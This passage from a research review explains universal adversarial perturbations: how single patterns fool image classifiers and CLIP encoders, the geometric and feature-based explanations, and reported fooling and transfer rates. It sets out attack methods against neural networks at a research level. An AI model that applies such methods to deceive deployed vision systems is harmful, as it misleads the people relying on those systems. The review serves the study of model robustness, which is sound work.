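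The smallest perturbation that fools both pictures is (1, 0.5), with a length of 1.12. The algorithm misses it because it never shortens an earlier push. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that they wanted a perturbation with a sufficiently small norm, not the smallest one. The order of the pictures also affects the result. For one network, five shuffles of the base set gave five perturbations that looked alike in style but were nearly at right angles to each other.

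### Results on the networks of 2016

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet images, about ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others. They limited the perturbations to an L-infinity norm of 10 or an L2 norm of 2,000, both on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. An average ImageNet image has an L2 norm of about 50,000, so the L2 limit is about 4% of that.

| Network | Fooling rate, L-infinity budget of 10 | Fooling rate, L2 budget of 2,000 |
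|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 85.6% |
| VGG-F | 93.7% | 87.0% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 84.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 88.5% |

Later attacks do better on the same networks, but these figures still matter to the argument because the rates on new pictures were within 2.5 points of those on the base set. A perturbation could fool its base set without any alignment between boundaries, by combining a separate push for each picture, but it would do little to new pictures.

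Perturbations computed from small base sets also fool many new pictures, which is further evidence of a shared weakness. With only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, the algorithm produced a perturbation that fooled more than 30% of new pictures on GoogLeNet, so most of the classes the perturbation disrupted can't have been well represented in the base set. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, used a better search and needed only 32 pictures, with random rotations and flips, to fool between 88% and 97% of pictures on six networks at the same L-infinity budget.

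The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one that produced them. A perturbation computed on one of the six networks in the table fooled each of the others on 39% to 74% of pictures, and the one computed on VGG-19 fooled every other network on at least 53%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called such perturbations "doubly universal", but all six networks are convolutional, meaning that they scan the picture with small filters. Ye and colleagues also tested vision transformers, which use a different mechanism called attention. Perturbations computed on convolutional networks fooled the transformers on only 13% to 32% of pictures, while those computed on transformers fooled convolutional networks on 22% to 57%. Much of the weakness that pictures share therefore seems to be specific to a family of networks. This is consistent with the claim that most pictures share a weakness,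 since a strong perturbation exists for each transformer too.

The wrong labels were concentrated in certain classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed pictures received. The graph fell into separate clusters, and within each cluster nearly all the arrows led to one label. The algorithm does not target particular labels, so these "dominant labels" come from the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that such labels occupy large regions of the space of all pictures, which would make them easy to reach from almost anywhere, but they did not measure the regions. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) also found dominant labels on the smaller VOC2012 dataset, but there the perturbation often swapped labels within a category, such as cat and dog,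 so nearby boundaries also matter.

They also tried to remove the weakness through training. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained the network for five more passes over the data, adding one of the ten to each picture with probability one half. For each picture, they used the smallest strength that fooled the network. A new attack on the retrained network fooled 76.2% of pictures, down from 93.7%. A second round with ten new perturbations raised the rate to 80.0%, and further rounds never got it below 76.2%.

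The network only had to learn to resist ten fixed patterns, which are a poor sample of what an attacker can do, so this result does not prove that the weakness is too deep to remove. Shafahi and colleagues, who kept updating the perturbation during training, got far better results, as did Mummadi and colleagues with shared adversarial training.

### How much size alignment saves

Judging whether a universal perturbation is surprisingly small requires an estimate of how large it would be if the decision boundaries near different images had nothing in common. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used random noise for this estimate, reasoning that if the boundaries face in unrelated directions, no single perturbation can do much better than a random one.

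In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction chosen beforehand, so a random vector of length $\ell$ typically moves a picture only $\ell/\sqrt{d}$ towards or away from its nearest boundary. If the smallest perturbation that changes the label has length $\|r\|_2$, a random one therefore has to be about $\sqrt{d}\,\|r\|_2$ long to change it. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) gives this estimate. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same scaling for linear classifiers with random weights and extends the analysis to boundaries that are roughly flat near the picture.

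Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 to fool a classifier on most ImageNet images. That is about $\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the smallest perturbation that works on a single image, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. With 150,528 pixel values, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so the smallest single-image perturbation must have a length of about 20,000 / 388, or roughly 50.

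| Perturbation | L2 norm on the 0-to-255 scale | Multiple of the single-input size |
|---|---|---|
| Single-input attack | about 50 | 1 |
| Universal perturbation | 2,000 | about 40 |
| Random perturbation | about 20,000 | about 400 |

The universal perturbation is about 40 times the size of an attack on one picture, but a tenth of the size expected if the images' weaknesses were not aligned.

The figure of 50 comes from a rounded number and a rule of thumb, but the DeepFool experiments measured single-input attacks directly. On CaffeNet, the average perturbation was 0.27% of the picture's norm, or about 135 for a norm of 50,000. By that measure, the universal perturbation is only about 15 times as large as a single-input one, and a random perturbation would have to be about 52,000, or 26 times as large as the universal one. The measured average may be higher partly because a few pictures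 lie unusually far from any boundary, which raises the average without affecting "most" pictures. Either way, the ratio of universal to single-input size and the ratio of random to universal size multiply to $\sqrt{d}$, so a smaller estimate of one means a larger estimate of the other.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the norm of 2,000 in advance as one that people would hardly notice, rather than searching for the smallest that works, and then measured how many pictures the algorithm could fool. A better search might reach the same 85% with a smaller perturbation, so the factor of 40 probably overstates how much larger a shared perturbation must be at that success rate. But DeepFool keeps going until each picture changes label, while the universal perturbation leaves about 15% of them unchanged, and fooling those as well would take a larger one.

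### Evidence from the boundary itself

The size comparison is indirect, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also looked at which way the boundaries face. The smallest perturbation $r(x)$ that changes a picture's label meets the boundary at right angles, just as the shortest path from a point to a wall does. Its direction, called the normal, therefore gives the boundary's orientation near that picture. They computed it for many pictures on CaffeNet, scaled each one to length 1, and placed them side by side in a matrix:

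$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2} \;\cdots\; \frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$

The singular values of $N$ measure how widely the normals spread. The largest corresponds to the direction the normals share most, and each later one to the most shared direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. For a linear classifier with two classes, all the normals lie along one line, so only one singular value is above zero. The values fall slowly for random directions but fell quickly on CaffeNet, which means that most of its normals lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixel values.

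They then tested whether that subspace is a source of universal perturbations. They drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors and added it to pictures that had not been used to compute the subspace. It fooled nearly 38% of them, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same norm from the whole space and 85% for the algorithm's perturbation.

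A rough calculation suggests that 38% is about what flat boundaries would give. Suppose a picture's normal lies entirely within the 100 dimensions. A random vector of norm 2,000 from that subspace typically moves the picture 2,000 / √100 = 200 along the normal, but half the time the move is away from the boundary. The picture would cross a boundary 50 away in about 40% of cases and one 135 away in about 25%. A random vector from the whole space moves the picture only about 5, so the 10% it fools are presumably pictures that were already very close to a boundary.

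On this simple model, a perturbation in a random direction could never fool more than half the pictures, however large it was. To fool 85%, an attacker must either choose the direction carefully within the subspace or exploit something other than flat boundaries. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues favoured the first explanation in 2016 and proposed the second a year later.

### Curved boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, begin by proving what alignment alone can deliver. Suppose that every picture is at distance 1 from a locally flat boundary, and that at least a share $1-\xi$ of the length of almost every normal lies in a subspace of $m$ dimensions. Then there is a vector $v$ with

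$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{\sqrt{e\,m}}{\delta\,(1-\xi)}$$

such that either adding or subtracting $v$ changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of pictures. The size grows with $\sqrt{m}$, where random noise grows with $\sqrt{d}$, so a small subspace makes for small perturbations.

The theorem is true but too weak to explain the results on deep networks. A linear classifier with 1,000 classes has $m = 999$, and fooling 85% of pictures means $\delta = 0.15$. The bound is then about 347 times the single-input distance, only slightly below the random-noise estimate of 388. The 2017 analysis notes that $m$ is typically larger than the number of classes for deep networks, which loosens the bound further. The theorem also counts a picture as fooled if either adding or subtracting the vector works. An attack that only adds the vector can do much worse, because with two balanced classes and a flat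 boundary, any one vector moves half the pictures the wrong way.

Curvature avoids both problems. In a flat slice through the space of pictures, the region with the correct label might be a disc of radius 10, with the picture inside it at distance 1 from the edge. A step at right angles to the shortest way out then leaves the disc after about 4.4 units in either direction, so the sign of the perturbation no longer matters. If the boundary were flat, a step in that direction would never reach it, however long. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call a boundary that curves around the picture like this "positively curved".

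Their main assumption is that there is a subspace of $m$ dimensions in which the boundary is positively curved along most directions, for almost every picture. It places no condition on the normals. If $\kappa$ measures the curvature, so that a larger $\kappa$ means a smaller disc, there is a universal perturbation with

$$\|v\|_2 \le \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

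that changes the label of at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of pictures, where $\beta$ is the share of directions in the subspace that may fail the curvature condition. The proof also gives a recipe: a random vector from the subspace should work.

They tried the recipe on LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the boundary bends, at the boundary point nearest to each of 100 training pictures. They then averaged the 100 matrices and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. As long as they kept only a few directions, the boundary was also positively curved in those directions on 1,000 new pictures. Random vectors from this small subspace fooled nearly 85% of new pictures at a fifth of the norm that random noise needs. The 2016 algorithm reached a rate close to this, but it needed at least 2,000 training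 pictures to do so. Random vectors from the subspace of normals did clearly worse.

This is better evidence than the 38% result, because a randomly chosen direction now does nearly as well as an optimised one. It also fits what the 2016 algorithm finds. For CaffeNet and LeNet, the boundary was strongly curved in slices through universal perturbations and almost flat in random slices, even though the algorithm has no term for curvature. It may also explain why retraining on ten patterns failed, since the curved subspace contains many other directions that an attacker can use. Jetley and colleagues (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, repeated the analysis and confirmed that different pictures largely share the same curved directions.

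The curvature measurements are less settled than the fooling rates. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested earlier formulas on spheres, where the correct curvature is one divided by the radius. The formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis was often wrong by several orders of magnitude. As written, it doesn't scale the gradient to length 1. A nearly identical formula by other researchers does, and its errors in the same test exactly match those that one spurious zero among otherwise correct values would produce. The 2017 analysis describes a proper projection, so the error may be only in how the thesis states the formula. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier work may have computed the right values for its own cases.

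Paiton and colleagues also reported a finding that is harder to reconcile with the 2017 theory. On CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training, the average curvature near test pictures tended to be negative, even within the directions in which the boundary was closest. But they chose those directions separately for each picture, whereas the theory needs positive curvature only in a few directions that many pictures share. They too found that more vulnerable networks have more strongly curved boundaries. For each of 100 test pictures, they also found 50 directions, all at right angles to one another, in which a boundary was close. With so many such directions near each picture, it is less surprising that some work for many pictures at once.

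### Disturbing a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, ignore the decision boundary and look inside the network. Their main assumption is that a perturbation is small enough for a hidden layer, one of the intermediate steps between the picture and the label, to respond to it linearly. If $f_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$, then

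$$f_i(x+v) - f_i(x) \approx J_i(x)\,v,$$

where the Jacobian $J_i(x)$ is the table of slopes that gives the effect of each pixel value on each output of the layer. A perturbation that disturbs the layer as much as possible for a whole batch of pictures should cause wrong labels further on. So they solve

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty = 10} \; \sum_j \|J_i(x_j)\,v\|_q^q ,$$

with $q = 10$ in most experiments. The solution is a generalised singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of one another. For an early layer of VGG-19 and 64 pictures, that stack would take up about 30 terabytes, so they never store it. They repeatedly multiply a trial pattern by the Jacobians and then by their transposes, rescaling each time, and the part of the pattern that the layer amplifies most comes to dominate.

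The best perturbations, each computed from the same 64 pictures, fooled 60% of the ImageNet validation set on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. Sixteen pictures were enough to fool 56% on VGG-19. The 2016 algorithm, given 128 pictures, fooled only about 20%. The objective uses no labels or loss, so these perturbations succeed only because the same pattern disturbs the layer for most pictures. Early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges, gave the best results, and the patterns look like edges. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that edge-like noise ruins a stage of processing that every picture goes through. That would also explain why the VGG-19 pattern fooled 60% of pictures on VGG-16, more than VGG-16's own pattern did.

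The theory is better at producing attacks than at predicting how well they work. If disturbing a layer causes the errors, a larger singular value should lead to a higher fooling rate, because it means a larger disturbance. But on VGG-16, one layer had a singular value of about 6,283 and a fooling rate of 50%, while another had 1,166 and 52%. Values from different layers may not be comparable, because layers differ in size and scale. The assumption of linearity is also doubtful at this budget. A pattern that changes every pixel value by 10 has an L2 norm of about 3,900, many times the distance to the nearest boundary. An early layer may still respond almost linearly to a change of that size, but the label does not. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the method to perturbations that change only a limited number of pixels.

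Ye and colleagues point to neural collapse, a pattern observed late in training in which the last layer's outputs for all pictures of a class shrink towards the class average. If those outputs become nearly identical, a perturbation that works on one picture should work on the others in its class. Their attack adjusts the perturbation to turn the last layer's output as far as possible from its direction for the clean picture. It beat the earlier universal attacks they compared it with on all six convolutional networks they tried. But neural collapse explains only why pictures of the same class share a weakness. Each of a thousand classes collapses to a different point, so something else must explain why one perturbation moves most of them.

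### What sharing still costs

The clearest evidence that the weakness is only partly shared comes from the 2016 experiments themselves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a perturbation made for one randomly chosen picture, scaled it up to the universal norm of 2,000, and added it to the other pictures. It fooled far fewer of them than the universal perturbation did, even though it was now about 15 to 40 times its original size. The sum of the single-input perturbations for the whole base set also did much worse. If all the boundaries faced the same way, either of these would have been nearly as good as the algorithm's result. The boundaries are aligned closely enough for a good compromise to exist, but an attacker has to search for it and use a larger perturbation than a single picture would need.

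The two accounts differ mainly in their baseline, and their figures of 40 times and one tenth describe the same perturbation. Mummadi and colleagues find a universal perturbation weak compared with attacks on single pictures, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues find it strong compared with random noise.

If alignment is what keeps universal perturbations small, a network without it should need much larger ones relative to its single-input attacks, and this prediction could be used to test the accounts. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that on MNIST most single-input perturbations lay in a small common subspace after ordinary training, but not after adversarial training. The ratio of the universal budget to the single-input budget should therefore rise with adversarial training, but in the street-scene experiment of Mummadi and colleagues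 it fell slightly. The two experiments differ in almost everything, including the images and the kind of attack, and nobody seems to have measured both the alignment and the ratio on the same networks.

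## The case that universal perturbations act as features

The shape of the decision boundary can explain why one small step changes the labels of many pictures, but not what the perturbation contains or why the new label is "sea lion" rather than something else. Zhang and colleagues argue that the perturbation contains features of a class, and that these are so strong that the photograph is only noise by comparison.

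### Correlating the logits

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues ran a network three times: on a photograph $a$, on a perturbation $b$ by itself, and on their sum $c = a + b$. Each run produces a full list of logits, $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the lists,

$$r(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}},$$

and the same for $L_b$ and $L_c$. The correlation is 1 if two lists rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relation. The input whose logits correlate better with $L_c$ contributes more to the result.

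They first checked the measure on pairs of ordinary photographs. In one pair, the correlations with the sum were 0.88 and 0.19, and the network gave the sum the same label as the photograph with the higher correlation, "wood rabbit". They repeated this with 1,000 random pairs on VGG-19. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. In the other 555, the network gave the sum some other label, and the two correlations were closer together.

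A targeted perturbation raises the target's logit both alone and on top of a photograph, so some correlation between $L_b$ and $L_c$ is inevitable. But with 1,000 classes and otherwise unrelated logits, a shared peak ten standard deviations high produces a correlation of only about 0.09. A strong correlation therefore means that the logits also vary together across many other classes.

The main demonstration uses one photograph, VGG-19 and the target "sea lion":

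| Added to the photograph | What the combined logits follow |
|---|---|
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | The photograph (correlation 0.91) |
| Targeted universal perturbation | The perturbation (correlation with the photograph close to 0) |
| Untargeted universal perturbation | The perturbation, by a smaller margin |
| Single-input perturbation | The photograph, although the label changes |

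The bottom row is surprising because a single-input perturbation changes the label even though the logits it produces, like those of random noise, have little to do with the final output. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it forms features of the target class only in combination with the photograph it was made for. This fits the idea that a single-input attack can erase structure as well as add it.

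If the photographs are only background, the choice of photographs used to compute the perturbation shouldn't matter much. Zhang and colleagues replaced ImageNet with two collections of everyday objects and one of scenes. With each collection, the resulting perturbations made GoogLeNet give the target label to 59% to 60% of ImageNet test pictures, and perturbations computed from ImageNet did no better. But plain white images and random noise worked less well than photographs. The perturbation apparently has to be optimized against the structure of real photographs, so calling them "noise" is not quite accurate.

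The same team found a clearer limit in *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020), which looked for a single perturbation that fools a network on some classes and leaves the others alone. On CIFAR-10, one such perturbation cut accuracy on five chosen classes from 90.9% to 9.4%, but on the other five only from 92.4% to 82.2%. The attack needed a separate term in its loss to protect the other classes, however. When the team optimised a perturbation on five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and ignored the rest, accuracy fell by 63 percentage points on the five and by 54 on the other 95. So a perturbation mostly overrides the photograph by default, but an attacker can make its effect depend on what the photograph shows.

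### Directions that serve accuracy and attacks alike

Zhang and colleagues show that a universal perturbation dominates the network's output, but not that its features help the network classify ordinary photographs. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley and colleagues argue that these features do help. They took the directions in which the boundary between one class and all the others curves most, averaged over many pictures. They then added increasing amounts of one direction to each picture and tracked the class's logit.

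Along one such direction for "frog", the frog logit rose on nearly every CIFAR-10 picture, whether they added the pattern or subtracted it. A deer with faint diamond-shaped stripes became a frog. Directions with negative curvature did the opposite and pushed frogs out of the class. The curves had almost the same shape on every picture and differed mainly in height, which means that the logit is roughly a sum of two separate parts:

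$$F_{\text{frog}}(x) \approx G(s) + H(x_{\text{rest}}).$$

Here $s$ is the amount of the direction present in the picture and $x_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else. Suppose raising $s$ by some amount adds 5 to $G$. The same increase then adds about 5 to the frog logit of any picture with the same starting $s$, whatever else the picture shows. The model will now classify any picture in which "frog" was less than 5 behind the leading class as a frog, so the direction works as a universal perturbation.

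Jetley and colleagues then measured the network's accuracy when they kept only the part of each picture that lay along the most curved directions. In many cases a fairly small number of these directions was enough for the network to classify about as well as before, while the flattest directions were nearly useless. Several kinds of attack, including the universal perturbations of 2016, lay largely within the directions that were useful for classification. When the researchers confined DeepFool to other directions, it needed much larger perturbations.

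If accuracy and vulnerability come from the same directions, removing some of them should reduce both, and an attacker should still be able to use those that remain. Jetley and colleagues tested this by shrinking ImageNet pictures from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging them again before AlexNet classified them. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 55.8%, and the share of existing DeepFool attacks that still worked fell from 100% to 33%. But tripling the strength of the same attacks raised that share to 89%, and the perturbations were still tiny compared with the pictures.

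The argument has a gap for universal perturbations, because a set of directions can be useful for classification as a whole even if some patterns within it are not. For example, two pixels might together separate cats from dogs, even though some combinations of their values never occur in an image of either. Jetley and colleagues also found no clear visual connection between their patterns and the corresponding classes. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, by Park and colleagues, reports a clear visual connection and tests directly whether the perturbations are useful for classification.

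### A comparison in which only sharing varies

Park and colleagues set out to isolate the effect of requiring an attack to work on many pictures. Their main dataset, ImageNet-M10, has ten broad classes such as "bird", "feline", "truck" and "fungus", each combining six ImageNet classes. The network is a ResNet-18 with 95.7% accuracy. Both kinds of attack are targeted, use PGD, and have the same budget, an L2 norm of 6.0 or an L-infinity norm of 8/255.

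The comparison is imperfect because the single-input attacks took ten steps, while the universal search made up to 100 passes over its base set. But the longer search also produces perturbations without clear shapes when the base set is small, so the extra steps probably don't explain the difference.

When magnified, the single-input perturbations look like static, but the universal ones contain dog and cat heads, birds, mushrooms, an insect and the outlines of cars and trucks. Perturbations aimed at particular kinds of bird show the outline of a chicken or the neck of an ostrich. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) found similar patterns for the class "goose", mostly near the borders of the perturbation, possibly because photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, where its features would compete with the pattern.

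The results vary in quality. For full ImageNet, Park and colleagues hand-picked the classes with the clearest patterns. On CIFAR-10, the search sometimes failed for "bird" and "cat", and the failed perturbations had no recognisable content.

A person can see a bird's head in a pattern while the network responds to something else in it. To check for this, Park and colleagues ran their patch test on 64 random pieces of the perturbation, each 80 pixels square and tested on its own. Under the L2 budget, some patches are much fainter than others, so they scaled all of them up to the norm of the strongest. Under both budgets, the patches that looked most like the target class were the most effective.

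This is good evidence that the visible shapes account for much of the attack's success, with two reservations. Park and colleagues judged the resemblance themselves, knowing the target and the success rates. Under the L-infinity budget, the meaningless-looking patches also contributed, since blanking them out or replacing them with copies of the best patches lowered the success rate.

The shifting test gave an equally clear difference. Single-input perturbations fell to the chance rate of 10% once shifted by more than eight pixels, while universal ones kept part of their effect after much larger shifts. Park and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require the pattern to depict anything. Let $T$ be a shift and $\delta$ a universal perturbation with target $t$. A shifted photograph is still an ordinary photograph, so $\delta$ should work on it:

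$$C(T(x) + \delta) = t.$$

Now shift the whole input back. If the network mostly ignores shifts of the whole input, the label stays the same, and

$$C(x + T^{-1}(\delta)) = t.$$

The shifted perturbation therefore works on the original photograph. Any perturbation that works on most photographs should pass this test on such a network, even if it looks like static.

### Retraining on nothing but perturbations

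A pattern can look like a bird and still contain little of what distinguishes real photographs of birds. Park and colleagues measured this using the concept of a non-robust feature, a property of the input that correlates with the correct label on ordinary pictures but that a small perturbation can reverse. Suppose some texture measurement is +0.01 on every bird and −0.01 on everything else. A classifier that uses it will be right every time until an attacker shifts the measurement by 0.02. Such features usually look like noise to people when isolated, according to *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026).

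The experiment follows a method from earlier work on single-input attacks:

1. Take a picture, such as one of a truck, and choose a new class at random, say "bird".
2. Add a perturbation that makes the original network answer "bird".
3. Label the picture "bird", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

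A person would judge nearly all the training labels wrong. The objects in the photographs are unrelated to the new labels, so the new network can learn about real birds only from the perturbations. With ten classes, random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

| Pictures and budget | Accuracy after training on single-input perturbations | Accuracy after training on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
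| ImageNet-M10, L2 norm of 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet-M10, L-infinity norm of 8/255 | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm of 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The new network learned far more about real pictures from the perturbations that look like static than from the ones with birds and cars in them. For comparison, Park and colleagues note that a ResNet-18 with random features gets more than 30% accuracy when only its final layer is trained on the real labels.

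Universal perturbations fail on some pictures, so the researchers left those pictures out and shrank the single-input training set to match. They also checked whether the remaining 13 points above chance came from ordinary visible features, which a perturbation can change slightly. In one check, they moved every label to the next class in a fixed cycle, so that a network relying on the visible object would always get the test wrong. Under the L-infinity budget, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%, still well above chance. Universal perturbations therefore contain some useful non-robust features, but not many.

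The score might also be low because universal perturbations for one target look much alike, so the new network could learn to detect their shared pattern without using any features of real birds. Park and colleagues tried using more distinct perturbations and making them look more varied, but neither change raised the accuracy much. Those changes may have been too small to rule out this explanation, since even a penalty designed to increase variety mostly rearranged the same shapes.

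They then varied the number of pictures that each perturbation had to work on:

| Pictures in the base set | Accuracy on real test pictures | Points above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 64.5 |
| 2 | 57.1% | 47.1 |
| 4 | 61.3% | 51.3 |
| 8 | 57.4% | 47.4 |
| 16 | 34.3% | 24.3 |
| 32 | 21.8% | 11.8 |
| 256 | 19.1% | 9.1 |

Recognisable shapes become obvious only from about 64 pictures. By then nearly all the loss of useful signal has happened, so the shapes can't have caused it. The rise from 57.1% to 61.3% suggests that these figures are uncertain by a few points. The figure for 256 is lower than the 23.2% given above, partly because Park and colleagues did not tune the training separately for each row.

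Having to split the budget between two pictures doesn't explain the loss. A single-input perturbation with half the budget gave 76.6%, while one shared by two pictures gave 57.1%. If splitting the budget were the cause, the two should be about equally informative. Variety among the pictures doesn't explain the loss either. Restricting the base set to a single class gave 23.9%, and restricting it to a single ImageNet class, such as one breed of dog, gave 27.1%.

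Park and colleagues suggest that a shared perturbation has to interact with different non-robust features in different pictures. A single-input attack may use many weak cues that each work only in the right surroundings, while a shared attack has to drop most of them and rely on a few strong ones. That would also fit the correlation results, but nobody counted the cues in these experiments.

### Transfer to other networks

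If different networks learn the same features, a perturbation made of those features should also work on networks the attacker never used. Park and colleagues computed perturbations on one ResNet-18 and tried them on another ResNet-18 and on a VGG-16. For every target class, the universal perturbations transferred less well than the single-input ones. This seems to contradict the 2016 results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, whose universal perturbations often fooled other networks.

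The two results measure different things. In 2016, any change of label counted as a success. Park and colleagues counted only the target label, and they compared universal perturbations with single-input ones that had already succeeded on the original network. Zhang and colleagues happened to report both kinds of success for the same perturbations, all aimed at "sea lion":

| Computed on | Tested on | Pictures misclassified | Pictures labelled "sea lion" |
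|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | VGG-16 | 83.4% | 44.5% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 83.0% | 13.7% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 55.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | 42.4% | 0.07% |
| GoogLeNet | AlexNet | 53.3% | 0.02% |

A perturbation can cause many errors on a network it wasn't made for, but almost never the intended error. The intended error transfers to a large extent only between the two VGG networks, which have nearly the same design.

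This is a problem for the strong version of the claim that universal perturbations are features. All of these networks would recognise a photograph of a sea lion. If the perturbation made for ResNet-152 depicted a sea lion the way a photograph does, it should at least occasionally make GoogLeNet predict that class. Universal perturbations seem to transfer between unrelated networks by causing general disruption, perhaps in the early, edge-detecting layers that Khrulkov and Oseledets attacked. The evidence for a particular class is mostly specific to one network or family.

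### CLIP and vision transformers

Newer work suggests that an attacker can make the class evidence transfer by making transfer a requirement of the attack. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a kind of model trained on captioned pictures from the web. A CLIP model has one encoder that turns a picture into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text, and training brings the lists for a picture and its caption close together. To classify a picture, the model picks the closest of several descriptions, such as "an image of a frog".

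Huang and colleagues optimised each targeted perturbation on 16, 32 or 64 image encoders, with a budget of 12/255, and tested it on nine others, seven of them vision transformers. Each perturbation had to make the encoders match any picture most closely to a sentence chosen by the attacker. Averaged over eight collections and ten target sentences, the perturbations succeeded on 75.8% of pictures when optimised on 16 encoders and 80.4% when optimised on 64. On ImageNet alone, the rates were 50.1% and 57.2%. CLIP encoders may be more alike than the classifiers that Zhang and colleagues used, so this isn't a controlled comparison with their near-zero rates. Still, the results show that targeted universal perturbations can work on networks they weren't optimised on.

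As the number of encoders grew, the success rate rose and the patterns became clearer to people. Even the untargeted patterns had visible content, usually something like buildings mixed with scraps of lettering. This content came from the networks, not the base set. Encoders fine-tuned on aerial photographs produced patterns that looked like aerial photographs, whether the base set was aerial pictures or ImageNet. We would expect this if universal perturbations are made of learned features.

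But Huang and colleagues conclude that what people recognise in a pattern differs from what the model responds to. They added the building-like pattern to several collections of pictures and recorded the labels from a large CLIP model. For food pictures, the most common labels were "cheese plate", "grilled cheese sandwich" and "cheesecake". The model labelled 99.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures "ray" and 87.6% of CIFAR-10 pictures "ship".

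That conclusion is a little too strong. Neither the food labels nor the CIFAR-10 labels include "building", so the model couldn't have given the answer a person would. When language models attached to CLIP-type encoders described perturbed photographs freely, they often mentioned book covers and words, and sometimes a building or a city, which is close to what people see. ImageNet is a fairer test because its labels include buildings, and the most common label there was "jay", a bird, on 18% of pictures.

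*X-Transfer Attacks* also includes an example where the comparison of images to noise only partly holds. The target was a great white shark flying over a bridge, and the photograph showed a city at night. One language model's caption was "A shark is flying over a city." The shark came from the perturbation and the city from the photograph. A dominant perturbation can appear to wipe out the image when a classifier has to choose one label, but a caption can include content from both.

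Superposition could explain how a pattern that resembles one thing activates another. A network in superposition stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap, and a pattern that activates one feature partly activates others. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that attacks can use these overlaps to raise the target class's score and lower the original class's score together, and that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't required. But if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that such training does not always do so.

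Other experiments with CLIP optimise a perturbation over many views of one picture instead of many pictures. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) computed attacks to make CLIP match a picture to a text about the University of Cambridge. A standard attack looked like noise. When the perturbation also had to work under added noise and small random shifts, the shapes of Cambridge buildings appeared. Building the perturbation from layers at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 made the image fully recognisable. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) also got recognisable images from an ordinary CLIP model by optimising over 32 altered views at once.

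Park and colleagues saw a weaker form of this in 2021. Perturbations computed on altered copies of a single photograph showed some of the same shapes as fully universal ones, but fainter. The shapes may therefore come from the need to work in many conditions, of which different photographs are one source. Separately, the layers at different resolutions favour smooth, natural-looking images even without any sharing. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same combination for that reason, and notes that unrestricted searches tend to find quirks of one model that transfer poorly.

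Huang and colleagues' results support the 2021 findings about how universal perturbations look. But they did not repeat the retraining experiment, so their work leaves open whether universal perturbations for CLIP also contain little useful signal.

### Whether a recognisable perturbation is a milder one

Two perturbations might both make a network label a truck "bird", where one looks like static and the other contains a faint bird's head. The bird's head seems the milder exploit, because the network is responding to something that a person would also count as a sign of a bird. The patch test suggests that this sign is what changes the label. The attack is also easier to understand, since someone who magnified the pattern could guess the intended label.

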